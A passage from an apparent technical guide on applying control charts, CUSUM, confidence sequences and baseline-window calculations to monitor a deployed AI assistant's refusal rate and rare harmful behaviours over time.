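The result is again about 3.7. If the readings on this chart are normally distributed, the method is exact apart from simulation noise. Does and colleagues warn that each run gives slightly different limits and suggest averaging about a hundred runs. Faraz's *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts* replaces the simulation with simple formulas, which also assume normality.

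The normality assumption can be avoided by redrawing from the 28 actual readings in step 2. Gandy and Kvaløy advise against this for charts of single readings when the baseline is small. Such charts depend on events that happen once in 370 days, about which 28 readings contain almost no information. Redrawing works better for charts that add up evidence over many readings, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart:

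Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − x̄)/s − ½), starting from S₀ = 0

Xₜ is the new reading, and x̄ and s are the baseline mean and standard deviation. The sum grows when a reading exceeds the mean by more than half a standard deviation, and it can't fall below zero. An alarm occurs when the sum reaches a threshold.

Gandy and Kvaløy simulated this chart with a baseline of 50 observations and a target average run length of 100. Without the adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than a fifth had average run lengths below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target. When the data came from a skewed distribution, the version that assumed normality didn't achieve the intended run lengths. The version that resampled from the baseline did much better, particularly with 500 observations.

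### What the wider limits cost

In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations, the adjusted CUSUM charts took only slightly longer to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Does and colleagues also describe the effect on detection as minimal and encourage practitioners to use the criterion. Knoth disagrees, arguing that the limits are often quite wide, which delays detection, and that the guarantee is hard to explain to the people who use the chart.

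Judging by the company's figures, how much a larger multiplier delays detection seems to depend mainly on the type of chart and the size of the change. If the baseline estimates are correct and the true refusal rate rises to an average of 5.5%, the chart of single readings takes about 86 days to raise an alarm with a multiplier of 3.73, compared with 18 days with a multiplier of 3. For a rise to 8%, the delay increases only from 1.6 to 2.6 days.

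According to a standard approximation, a CUSUM chart with the same guarantee of 370 days would detect the rise to 5.5% in about six days without the adjustment and about ten with it. This chart is more sensitive to errors in the baseline mean because it adds them up, but the guarantee delays detection by about four days instead of more than two months. For small, lasting changes, the company would do better to use a CUSUM chart than to accept such wide limits for single readings.

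Knoth proposes a less demanding criterion, which limits the probability of a false alarm within a planned period, averaged over all baselines. The company would have a 24% chance of a false alarm in the first hundred days if its limits were known perfectly, and about a 33% chance with limits estimated from 28 days. A multiplier of about 3.2 brings the chance back to roughly 24%, and the chart then detects the rise to 5.5% in about 27 days. However, this gives an individual company less protection, because one baseline in ten would still have an average run length below about 114 days. The criterion suits a team that will soon review its limits, but the 90% guarantee is safer if the limits will stay in place for a long time.

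Every version of the multiplier depends on the model of the readings used to calculate it. Little research combines the guarantee with correlated readings, according to Does and colleagues. If the company's refusal rate varies slowly, its 28 daily readings contain less information than 28 independent readings would, and a multiplier of 3.73 will not provide the 90% guarantee.

### Twenty indicators at once

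Watching several indicators also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each have a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per day, there will be one about every 19 days. Even two charts have some effect. The textbook scheme for monitoring an average uses one chart for the mean and another for the range, and *Monitoring the Process Mean When Standards Are Unknown* identifies this double charting as one of three causes of poor performance, along with estimation error and the assumption of normality.

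Estimating the limits makes the problem worse. If each of the 20 indicators has its own independent 28-day baseline, the average false alarm rate per indicator is almost 0.6%, and the company should expect a false alarm about every nine days. A single indicator might by chance have a baseline with wide limits, but among 20, about five will have estimated standard deviations at least 10% too low, and these will cause many of the alarms.

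The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of indicators. For one false alarm a year across all 20, each needs a rate of about 0.0135% a day, which puts its limits 3.82 standard deviations from the mean. Errors in the baseline change the false alarm rate more at these wider limits. A 10% underestimate of the standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.6 when the limits are at three standard deviations, and by more than four when they are at 3.82. The company should therefore correct for the number of indicators first and then apply the guarantee to the stricter target.

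Real indicators are rarely independent. A day with more refusals will probably also have shorter answers, so false alarms on the two charts tend to coincide, and dividing the rate by 20 is stricter than necessary. A single chart for all the indicators can use these relationships. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that estimates the joint distribution of all the variables and raises an alarm when a new combination of values is too improbable. It can flag a day with many refusals and unusually long answers even if both values are within their own limits.

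A joint chart requires many more estimates than separate charts because it uses the correlations between indicators. Twenty indicators have 190 pairwise correlations, and 28 days of data are far too few to estimate them all well. A joint chart makes more sense for three or four closely related indicators, with separate charts for the rest.

### Looking again at the same data

The charts of single readings compare each day's new data with the limits. Suppose the company instead wants to know whether the average refusal rate since a software update differs from 4%. Every day it pools all the readings since the update, computes a 95% confidence interval for the average, and reports a change as soon as the interval excludes 4%.

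Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true average, but the company computes a new one every day, so the chance of at least one error grows. Even if nothing has changed and the standard deviation is known, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the first 20 intervals will exclude 4%. The chance rises to about 37% for the first 100 intervals and approaches 100% if the company keeps checking indefinitely.

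A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each day, that all contain the true average at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. The company can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) developed confidence sequences that do not require normal data. For normal readings with a known standard deviation σ, one version is:

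x̄ₜ ± (σ/t) √((t + ρ) ln((t + ρ) / (ρα²)))

Here x̄ₜ is the average of the first t readings after the update, α is 0.05, and ρ is a positive constant that the company chooses in advance. A small ρ makes the intervals narrower early in the series, and a large one makes them narrower later.

The formula comes from a running measure of evidence against a proposed average μ:

Mₜ = √(ρ/(t + ρ)) × exp(Dₜ² / (2σ²(t + ρ)))

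Dₜ is the sum of the first t differences between the readings and μ. The measure M starts at 1. If μ is the true average, the expected value of M tomorrow always equals its value today, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. Likewise, M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if μ is the true average. The confidence sequence keeps every μ for which M is still below 20.

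With ρ = 3.5, the confidence sequence after 28 days gives an interval of the average plus or minus 0.68 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary confidence interval. After 100 days, the margins are 0.37 and 0.23. The sequence is about 1.6 times as wide because it stays valid however often the data are checked. If the rate had risen to 5.5% on the day of the update, the sequence would typically exclude 4% after about a week. It would take much longer to detect a rise that came several months later, because the average would still include all the earlier readings.

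Comparing the confidence sequence with 4% again assumes that the baseline estimate is exact. The 28-day baseline mean has a standard error of 0.22 points, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 points almost one time in five. After about five months, the sequence is narrow enough to exclude a baseline that is off by that much, and the company would report a change that never happened. The company can correct for this simply by computing a 97.5% confidence interval for the baseline average and a 97.5% confidence sequence for the new average, and reporting a change only when the two no longer overlap. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, if the readings are independent and the standard deviation is right.

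## How long the baseline window must be

The baseline window must be long enough for whichever purpose needs the most days. Twenty-eight days is enough to estimate the company's average refusal rate fairly well, but too short to set alarm limits without assuming a distribution, and far too short to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The window must also start after the last known change to the system, because earlier readings describe a different system.

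That maximum can be short. DeepSeek made ten releases under one name in nineteen months, an average of about one every two months, so a 90-day window would usually have contained at least one. Suppose the company's true refusal rate rises from 4% to 5.5% halfway through its 28-day baseline window. The baseline mean is then about 4.75%, and the upper three-standard-deviation limit rises from 7.6% to about 9.1%. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that collecting more samples doesn't help in this situation, because the average mixes two periods and depends on how much of each the window contains.

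### Estimating the average

Suppose the company compares the average of its last seven days with the baseline average, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The smallest detectable shift is the change in the true rate that this test would find 80% of the time. For w recent days, m baseline days and independent readings with a standard deviation of σ, it is:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/w + 1/m)

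The test reports a change when the two averages differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of the results to pass that point. With the company's σ of 1.19 percentage points, the smallest detectable shifts, in points, are:

| Recent window | 7 baseline days | 28 baseline days | 90 baseline days | Unlimited baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
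| 1 day | 3.56 | 3.39 | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| 7 days | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 28 days | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Lengthening the baseline soon brings little improvement, because the length of the recent window also limits how small a shift the company can detect. With seven recent days, extending the baseline from 7 to 28 days lowers the smallest detectable shift from 1.8 to 1.4 points, but even an unlimited baseline lowers it only to 1.26. A baseline four times as long as the recent window gets within 12% of that limit. To detect smaller shifts, the company has to average over more recent days and wait longer for a result.

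Solving the formula for m gives the baseline length needed to detect a chosen shift. With seven recent days, the company needs 17 baseline days to detect a shift of 1.5 points, 30 days for 1.4 points and 109 days for 1.3 points, but no baseline is long enough to detect a shift of 1.2 points.

Grading more conversations each day can help more than extending the baseline. With 28 baseline days, grading 5,000 conversations a day instead of 500 lowers the standard deviation to 0.85 points and the smallest detectable shift from 1.4 to 1.0. Doubling the baseline to 56 days while still grading 500 a day would lower the smallest detectable shift only to 1.3.

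These figures assume that the company knows the standard deviation. If it had to estimate it from seven baseline days alone, the shift in the first column would rise from 1.8 to about 2.1 points. Correlation between days also lowers the effective number of readings in both windows. If the true daily rates had a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the smallest shift the company could detect with 28 baseline days would rise from 1.4 to about 1.8 points.

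The standard deviation also differs from model to model. *GardenBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same tasks every day and reported their daily accuracy for 17 to 31 August 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to their averages, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro fluctuated most. A model whose readings have twice the standard deviation needs four times as many days in both windows for the same precision. A window length that worked for one model may therefore be too short for another.

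*GardenBench* found no consistent trend in any model, but fifteen days are too few to reveal anything except a steep one. If daily scores are independent, a test for a straight-line trend over fifteen days has 80% power only when the total drift exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations. Likewise, if the company checks its own baseline for stability over 28 days, it would reliably notice a steady drift only if the refusal rate moved by about 2.1 percentage points from the first day to the last, for example from 3% to 5%. Over 90 days, a drift of 1.2 points would be enough.

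### Setting limits for unusual days

Alarm limits depend on the edges of the distribution, and a short record contains few readings there. To use Wilks's limits, the smallest and largest baseline readings, a company needs 93 independent readings to have 95% confidence that the limits will contain at least 95% of future days. A company that cares only about increases can use the largest reading alone, and then it needs 59. That limit is too low only if all 59 readings fall below the level that 5% of days exceed, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Three-standard-deviation limits should contain 99.73% of days, and to match that with two Wilks limits at the same confidence, the company would need about 1,750 daily readings, or nearly five years of data.

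Ranking new days against the baseline also requires a long window, at least 370 days for a false alarm rate of 0.27%, or 740 if the test is two-sided. With exactly 370 days, a one-sided test would raise an alarm only for a reading above all of them.

If the company assumes that its readings follow a normal distribution, it can set limits much sooner, but they will be wider. The next table applies the earlier tolerance formula to windows of different lengths. The formula gives 90% confidence that the limits contain 99.73% of ordinary days. The delays are calculated on the assumption that the estimated mean and standard deviation are correct.

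| Baseline window | Multiplier | Upper limit | Average delay after a rise to 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.29 | 10.3% | about 25 years |
| 14 days | 4.22 | 9.0% | 300 days |
| 28 days | 3.73 | 8.4% | 86 days |
| 56 days | 3.46 | 8.1% | 46 days |
| 90 days | 3.34 | 8.0% | 36 days |
| 180 days | 3.23 | 7.8% | 28 days |
| Unlimited | 3.00 | 7.6% | 18 days |

With one week of baseline, a chart of single readings can have this guarantee or detect moderate changes, but not both. Most of the improvement from a longer baseline comes in the first two or three months. For other charts, a team that can't extend its window can use Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap adjustment.

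A recent simulation also supports using about a hundred readings. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, studied a CUSUM chart for the ratio of two measurements in production runs of only 30 inspections. The chart was meant to average 30 inspections before a false alarm, counting a run without one as 31. Tran simulated 200 baselines each of 25, 50 and 100 subgroups, designed a chart from each baseline, and calculated the chart's true average. With ten measurements per subgroup, 5% of charts averaged fewer than 24.0 inspections when the baseline had 25 subgroups, 26.9 when it had 50, and 27.9 when it had 100. Tran recommends at least 100 subgroups where the guarantee has to be firm.

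Those differences look small only because the count stops at 31. If the false alarm rate were constant during a run, an average of 30 would mean a false alarm in about 6% of unchanged runs, while an average of 24 would mean one in about 42%. For the company, a subgroup is a day's sample, so collecting 100 would take more than three months. The figure of 100 comes from one kind of chart, with normally distributed data and a short planned run. Stricter criteria for long-running charts led to requirements of thousands of readings.

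Formulas for the number of readings need the same caution. One formula is 400/(n − 1) subgroups of n measurements, which gives 100 subgroups of five. For daily samples of 500 conversations, it would give less than one day, because it ignores differences between days. Jiang and Yang treat this formula as a speculative generalisation.

According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), a typical guideline is to pick a steady period and collect 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each. Most users then assume the period was steady without checking whether the readings were independent or had a constant mean and variance. The review adds that neural-network charts usually need far more initial samples.

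### Covering the weekly cycle

A baseline window that isn't a whole number of weeks long gives too much weight to some days. In the earlier example, the assistant refuses 4.4% of conversations on weekdays and 3.0% at weekends. A ten-day window that starts on a Monday has an expected average refusal rate of 4.12%, and one that starts on a Saturday has 3.84%. Any whole number of weeks gives 4.0%.

One week removes this bias, but it contains only one of each day of the week. If the rate is low on that Sunday, the company can't tell whether Sundays are usually low or that one was unusual. In the example, weekdays and weekends differ by 1.4 points, and daily readings vary around the average for their type of day with a standard deviation of 1.00 point. A test at the 5% level would detect the difference 39% of the time with one week of data, 66% with two weeks, 83% with three and 92% with four.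 Four weeks is therefore a reasonable minimum for a cycle of this size, and a weaker cycle would need more.

Separate limits for weekends take even longer to estimate, since a week has only two weekend days. The company would need fourteen weeks to collect 28 weekend readings, and 28 weeks to collect 28 Sunday readings. If weekdays and weekends vary about equally around their averages, the company can avoid most of this delay by subtracting the average for each kind of day and then estimating one standard deviation for all days.

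Taking readings every hour doesn't make up for having fewer weeks of data. A week of hourly readings gives 168 numbers, but it still includes only one Sunday and one Monday morning. If a news story or a busy customer raises the refusal rate for a day, all 24 of that day's readings will be high. Splitting a day's 500 conversations into hourly groups of about 21 also makes each reading noisier without adding any conversations.

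The study by Tschisgale and Wulff illustrates the same limit. They collected answers at 693 points in time, but over only twelve and a half weeks. The frequencies they report are all multiples of one cycle per 22 days, which suggests that they analysed the data in stretches of about 22 days. The periods closest to a week that such an analysis can represent are 7.3 and 5.5 days. The researchers interpret their peaks at these two periods as a single weekly cycle blurred by limited frequency resolution. Hourly queries wouldn't have improved the resolution, which depends on the length of time covered. The study's weekly averages also stayed much closer to the overall mean than its daily averages did, which is a practical argument for using whole weeks even if the cycles are doubtful.

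### Ruling out rare behaviour

For rare behaviour, the number of conversations matters more than the number of days. If the grader finds no threats in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate of threats is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were at that limit, a sample of n conversations would have a 5% chance of containing no threats. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 300,000 graded conversations with no threats, so the length of the window depends on how many it grades per day.

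| Rate to rule out | Conversations needed | At 500 a day | At 50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | under 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 days | 6 days |

*SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records in a collection match a description, uses a different confidence level. When a sample of n records contains no matches, it sets the upper limit at the rate that would produce such a sample 10% of the time, which gives 2.3/n. But it never reports an upper limit below 1%, so its figures can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 even when a very large sample contains no matches.

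The calculation assumes independent conversations and a grader that misses nothing. If the grader misses one threat in ten, the company needs about 333,000 conversations instead of 300,000. Repeated requests from one customer add little information, so the total may have to be much larger. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would produce about thirty false positives in 300,000, so a person has to read the flagged conversations before the team can say that it found no threats.

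Ruling out a rate is also easier than showing that it has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs changes the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on a public list of 520 harmful prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. The company's 14,000 conversations without a threat would halve the odds of a rate of 1 in 10,000 compared with 1 in 20,000. To reduce those odds tenfold, the company would need about 46,000 such conversations.

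Two of Kaur's observations suggest ways to shorten the wait. First, a stricter grader that also flags borderline cases raises the rate and makes it easier to measure. For example, the company could count blocked attempts at unauthorised tool calls as well as completed ones. Second, the company can write probes that provoke the behaviour. In Kaur's example, if a probe draws a harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. These rates are illustrative, and the company has to show that its probes separate safe models from unsafe ones.

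Measuring a low rate takes even more data than ruling it out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the relative standard error of a plain sample as √((1 − p)/(np)), so a relative standard error of 10% requires observing about 100 events. For unauthorised tool calls at 1 in 5,000, the company would need 500,000 conversations, or ten days of its full traffic. At 1 in 100,000, it would need 200 days of traffic.

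Control charts for counts that are mostly zero may need more than 5,000 baseline observations before they behave as they would with known parameters, according to *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024). The paper also provides adjusted limits for smaller baselines, but these restore the average run length only across all baselines taken together, so an individual team can still get poor limits.

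### When the model changes before the window is full

A provider may replace a model every two months, but the company needs three months of readings for a baseline. The company can begin monitoring sooner in several ways, each of which replaces missing data with an assumption.

A self-starting chart begins after a handful of readings and updates its limits every day. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) describes a version for many variables at once. The user screens a small initial sample for outliers, estimates the parameters and tests the next observation against them. If that observation raises no alarm, the user adds it to the baseline, updates the estimates and moves on to the next. For a single indicator, the test statistic is:

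T = (X − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))

Here x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m earlier readings, and X is the new reading. If the readings are independent and normal, T follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so the false alarm rate is correct from the start, but the early limits are very wide. With an estimated mean of 4.0% and an estimated standard deviation of 1.19 points, the company's upper limit is about 30% after three days, 10.2% after seven, 8.5% after fourteen and 8.0% after 28.

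A self-starting chart also assumes that the process was stable at the start and that any later change will raise an alarm quickly. Suppose the true refusal rate rises to 5.5% after fourteen days. If the estimates are right, the first reading at the new level has only about a 1% chance of raising an alarm. If there is no alarm, that reading is added to the baseline. Two weeks later, half of the baseline comes from the new level, the running average has reached about 4.75%, and the chart is less likely to detect the change than it was on the first day after the rise.

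Shadow runs collect readings on a new version before its release. The company sends the new version copies of live requests and grades the answers, but shows users only the old version's answers. Both versions receive the same traffic on the same days, so changes in the traffic largely cancel out of the comparison. If they cancel completely, seven days with 500 requests a day are enough to detect a difference as small as about 1.3 points. Comparing the seven days before the release with the seven days after it can detect only differences of 1.8 points or more.

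The shadow version needs the same system prompt, filters and tools as the released one, but it can't be allowed to send real emails. Long conversations are harder to shadow because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer. Shadow runs are impossible when the provider changes the model without notice. When the company has advance access, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests a formal check before adoption. The team groups its test items by risk, runs each item several times, records the results with the prompt and model versions, and reviews the update if any group exceeds its threshold.

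Partial pooling uses readings from the previous version, but gives them less weight. Suppose the average refusal rates of successive versions typically differ with a standard deviation of τ. After m days, the estimate for the new version is:

estimate = w × (new average) + (1 − w) × (old average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

If τ is 1 point and the new version averages 5.2% in its first week, w is 0.83 and the estimate is 5.0%. The old version's history adds as much information as σ²/τ² extra days of readings, or 1.4 days here. If τ were 0.3 points, the history would add about 16 days. Pooling the average helps only when versions behave very similarly. A company that has seen only three or four versions cannot estimate τ well.

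The standard deviation is better suited to pooling. Much of the day-to-day variation comes from the users, who don't change when the model does. If the company pools the variation from the old version's 28 days and the new version's first seven, the upper limit is about 8.1% instead of 10.2%. Pooling assumes that the new version responds to changes in traffic about as strongly as the old one did.

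Bayesian charts treat earlier data similarly, as a prior distribution that new readings gradually revise. Their results depend on how much weight the earlier data receive. In *A semi-empirical Bayesian chart to monitor Weibull percentiles* (2013), the prior values could be wrong by 25% in either direction without much effect on the chart, because the control limits became almost the same after about three samples. But in *A first look at the performances of a Bayesian chart* (2015), lengthening the baseline from ten samples to twenty narrowed the control interval from about 0.15 to 0.12, and the chart then missed a real change in the next fifteen samples. When the chart started from only the last ten baseline samples, it detected the change after ten samples. The second result comes from one dataset, and the additional baseline samples were drawn from the original ten, but any chart that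 tracks a running estimate moves slowly when old data dominate that estimate.

The alarm threshold should reflect how uncertain the estimate still is, whichever data go into the prior. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) simulates many futures in which nothing changes, using parameter values that are plausible given the baseline, and sets the threshold to give the desired false alarm rate over a planned period. A shorter baseline leaves more values plausible, so an alarm requires stronger evidence of a change.

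The company can collect readings fastest with probe sets, because it doesn't have to wait for users. Running the earlier 1,000-prompt set 24 times in one day would reduce the standard deviation of the new version's average refusal rate on those prompts from 0.32 to 0.07 points, if the answers in different runs are independent. The company still wouldn't know how the rate varies between days or servers. The service must also treat the probes like ordinary requests, and the probes must represent live traffic if the baseline is to describe it.

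### What current guidance recommends

Published guidance rarely specifies how long the baseline window should be, and rarely explains the lengths it does give. There is also no agreement on what should serve as the baseline. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), it may be the training data, a reference dataset, a validated period or another point of comparison.

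*RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends collecting production data over a "representative time period" that includes busy and quiet hours and seasonal variation, but gives no number of days. Taken literally, this requires at least a year of data, and few models go that long without a change. It is more practical to cover the weekly cycle and note events that a short baseline can't include, such as the start of a school term. AWS also suggests the training data as a possible baseline, but a company that buys access to a language model doesn't have that data.

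Practitioners' websites give more specific lengths. AgentSPC, a site about process control for AI agents, recommends running a fixed set of at least 50 to 100 examples every day for 14 to 21 days, and for another 7 to 14 days after a deliberate change. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* recommends running a new system for 7 to 14 days without alerts, then basing limits on the latest seven days. At least one commercial drift monitor compares seven recent days with a 30-day baseline. These lengths are evidence only of what practitioners do, and neither website derives its figures from a false alarm rate or a smallest detectable shift.

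If the company sets three-standard-deviation limits on its chart from seven daily readings, errors in the estimated standard deviation alone raise the average false alarm rate from 0.27% to 2.4%, or about one day in forty. The rate is 1.0% with 14 days, 0.7% with 21 and just over 0.5% with 30. A seven-day baseline is therefore too short for a chart of single readings, but a 30-day one is a sensible choice for comparing weekly averages.

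The US government has so far described the problem without setting a standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) reports on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning that the area has received too little attention. It lists detecting drift, the effort of tracking performance over long periods, and the shortage of reliable reference answers as barriers.

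The right cadence, or how often to measure, is among the report's open questions. Workshop participants asked whether a fixed schedule or particular events should trigger a new measurement, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous. Rao and colleagues don't answer these questions or recommend a baseline length. Their report documents what practitioners find difficult, so a team can't cite it to justify a 30-day window. Cadence does affect how long a baseline takes to collect, since 93 readings take three months at one a day and almost two years at one a week.

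### A procedure for choosing the length

The steps below use the company's assistant as an example. Its provider last announced a change 45 days ago.

1. **Decide which change matters and how soon the team must find it.** The company wants to detect a rise from 4% to 6% by comparing the latest seven days with the baseline.

2. **Find the maximum.** List every known change to the model, system prompt, filters, tools and grader. The time since the latest one is the longest usable window, which is 45 days here.

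3. **Estimate the variation.** Use the readings since that change, or a pilot of at least two weeks if there are none. The company finds a standard deviation of 1.19 points and a correlation of about 0.2 between successive readings.

4. **Calculate the minimum for the average.** The formula gives five days for a shift of two points if the days are independent. Allowing for the correlation in both windows raises this to about two weeks.

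5. **Count whole cycles.** Four weeks are enough to show the difference between weekdays and weekends, so this minimum is 28 days.

6. **Choose how to set the alarm limits.** Wilks's limits would take 93 days, which exceeds the maximum. The company checks that its readings look roughly normal and uses the wider limits with the 90% guarantee instead.

7. **Convert rare behaviours into numbers of conversations.** To rule out threats at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 conversations, or 60 days at its present rate of grading. It has a cheap classifier screen all 50,000 conversations a day for threats, and a person reads the ones it flags.

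8. **Compare the largest remaining minimum with the maximum.** The largest is now 28 days. Since the system has been stable for 45, the company uses six whole weeks, which lowers the multiplier for its limits from 3.73 to about 3.55, or slightly more to allow for the correlation. If the minimum had exceeded the maximum, the company would have had to accept a larger detectable shift or use a self-starting chart, shadow runs, pooling or probes.

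9. **Record the choice.** The record should include the dates of the window, the number of readings, the type of chart, the assumptions about distribution and correlation, and the false alarm rate the company is aiming for. Anyone who later finds that one of these no longer holds can then recalculate the length.

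## Fixed, moving and restarted baselines

Even a long enough baseline window can give the wrong limits if the refusal rate changes during the window or after it. A fixed baseline stays in place until someone replaces it, whereas a moving baseline uses the most recent readings. A company can also restart the baseline by retiring the old window and estimating from a new one. The examples below use the earlier 28-day window, with 500 conversations a day, a mean refusal rate of 4.0%, a standard deviation of 1.19 percentage points and an upper limit of 7.6%.

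### A change inside the window

Suppose the true refusal rate is 4% for the first 14 days of the window and 7% for the next 14. The baseline mean is about 5.5%. The standard deviation rises to about 2 points because it now includes the difference between the two halves as well as the variation within each. The upper limit becomes 5.5 + 3 × 2.0 = 11.5%, and the lower limit falls below zero.

These limits make it harder to detect both the change that has already happened and later ones. A day at the new rate of 7% has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the old limit of 7.6%, but only about a one-in-1,600 chance of exceeding the new limit of 11.5%. If the rate then rose to 9%, the company would wait about 20 days for an alarm instead of one or two. A fall back to 4% would raise no alarm at all.

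The limits depend on how the company calculates the standard deviation. The usual formula ignores the order of the days. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital staff, instead recommends using the average size of the change from one point to the next. In the example, only one of the 27 day-to-day changes includes the jump. This method gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points and limits of about 1.5% and 9.5%. The chance that at least one of the 28 readings falls outside the limits is about 50%, compared with 1% for the usual formula. However, as with Laney's correction, autocorrelation can make these limits too narrow, so a reading outside them may not mean a jump.

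### Checking the window for change points

Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, recommend plotting the data before doing anything else. A jump from 4% to 7% would be obvious on a plot of daily readings. For smaller changes they suggest change-point methods, which look for a lasting shift and estimate when it happened. A simple version has three steps:

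1. Split the window after day 1, then after day 2, and so on up to day 27. For each split, divide the difference between the two averages by its standard error.
2. Keep the largest result, ignoring its sign.
3. Shuffle the days many times, repeat the first two steps each time, and check how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large.

The split after day 14 gives a difference of about six standard errors, which shuffled data would almost never produce. Because the test tries 27 splits, the company can divide the 5% false-alarm rate by 27, which gives a cautious threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. A rise from 4% to 6% halfway through the window would exceed this threshold about three times in four, but a rise to 5.5% would exceed it less than half the time. Changes near either end of the window are harder to detect. A rise five days before the end would have to be about 2.5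 percentage points to have the same three-in-four chance of detection.

A window may contain several changes. *Phase I analysis of hidden operating status for wind turbine* (2019) uses a method that repeatedly divides the record at change points and obtains its p-values by shuffling, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The analyst then removes the segment whose mean has shifted most and repeats the analysis on the rest. This makes sense for a turbine that has a normal state and occasional faults. But in the refusal example the two halves are equally long, and the company can't tell from the readings alone which half is normal.

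Wu's distribution-free charts label each day as high or low. They can count unbroken runs of high days or use a scan statistic, the largest number of high days in any stretch of a chosen length. If the company sets the threshold at the median, 14 of its 28 days are high, and about 12 of those should fall in the last 14 days. If the order were random, at most 0.3% of 28-day windows would contain a 14-day stretch with 12 or more high days.

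The scan statistic also shows where in the record to look for instability. Wu applied it to 40 sample averages of piston-ring diameters from a textbook. The threshold marked eight as high, and five of these fell within six consecutive samples near the end (p = 0.012). A ten-sample scan with a lower threshold pointed to the same part of the record, as did the longest unbroken run. In simulations with 50 and 100 readings, the method did better than three existing tests on heavy-tailed data but worse on skewed data. It works best when the scan is as long as the unstable period, whose length the company usually doesn't know in advance.

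### Deleting awkward days

A team should delete a baseline reading only if it has found the cause. Some practitioners automatically delete every reading outside the limits, which Jones-Farmer and colleagues call unwise. They calculate that 50 readings from a stable process have a 12.6% chance of including at least one outside three-standard-deviation limits, even when those limits are known exactly.

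Deleting days also makes the process look steadier than it is. Suppose the company removes every day more than two standard deviations from the mean, which is usually one or two days out of 28. If the readings are normally distributed, this lowers the estimated standard deviation by about 12%. The three-standard-deviation limits then produce a false alarm about every 120 days instead of every 370. If the company repeats the procedure with the new limits, it will delete more ordinary days and narrow the limits further.

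When a check finds a lasting change, Jones-Farmer and colleagues say it would be a mistake to combine the data from before and after it, so the company has to choose one period as the baseline. If a faulty filter caused the 7% days and an engineer has repaired it, the company should use the first 14 days. If the company deliberately introduced a stricter filter and wants to keep it, it should use the last 14 days. If nobody knows the cause, the company should keep the earlier baseline for comparison and treat the rise as unresolved. Deleting the high days would make the record look tidy, but the assistant would still refuse 7% of conversations.

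Self-starting charts need the same check, because a change in the first few readings can badly distort their estimates. Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe a proposal to run such a chart a second time, from the newest reading back to the oldest. The chart then reaches the early readings last, when it has many later ones to compare them with.

### A slow rise after the window

A clean baseline can still become outdated. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore add a Phase III to process control, in which the team regularly checks whether recent readings still fit the Phase I model. They suggest that more frequent false alarms could trigger a check, but they don't specify how often the regular checks should happen. A team can easily mistake the first alarms of a slow rise for false ones, so it needs to investigate them before replacing the limits.

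A moving baseline compares each reading with the average of the previous 28 days. Suppose the refusal rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, from 4% to 9% in 100 days. The average is then always about 14.5 days out of date, so it is only about 0.7 points below the current rate. The figures in the table assume correct estimates of the mean and standard deviation for both charts.

| Days since the rise began | True refusal rate | Fixed upper limit | Chance of exceeding it | Moving upper limit | Chance of exceeding it |
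|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| 28 | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 6.5% | 7.6% | 22% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| 71 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 50% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
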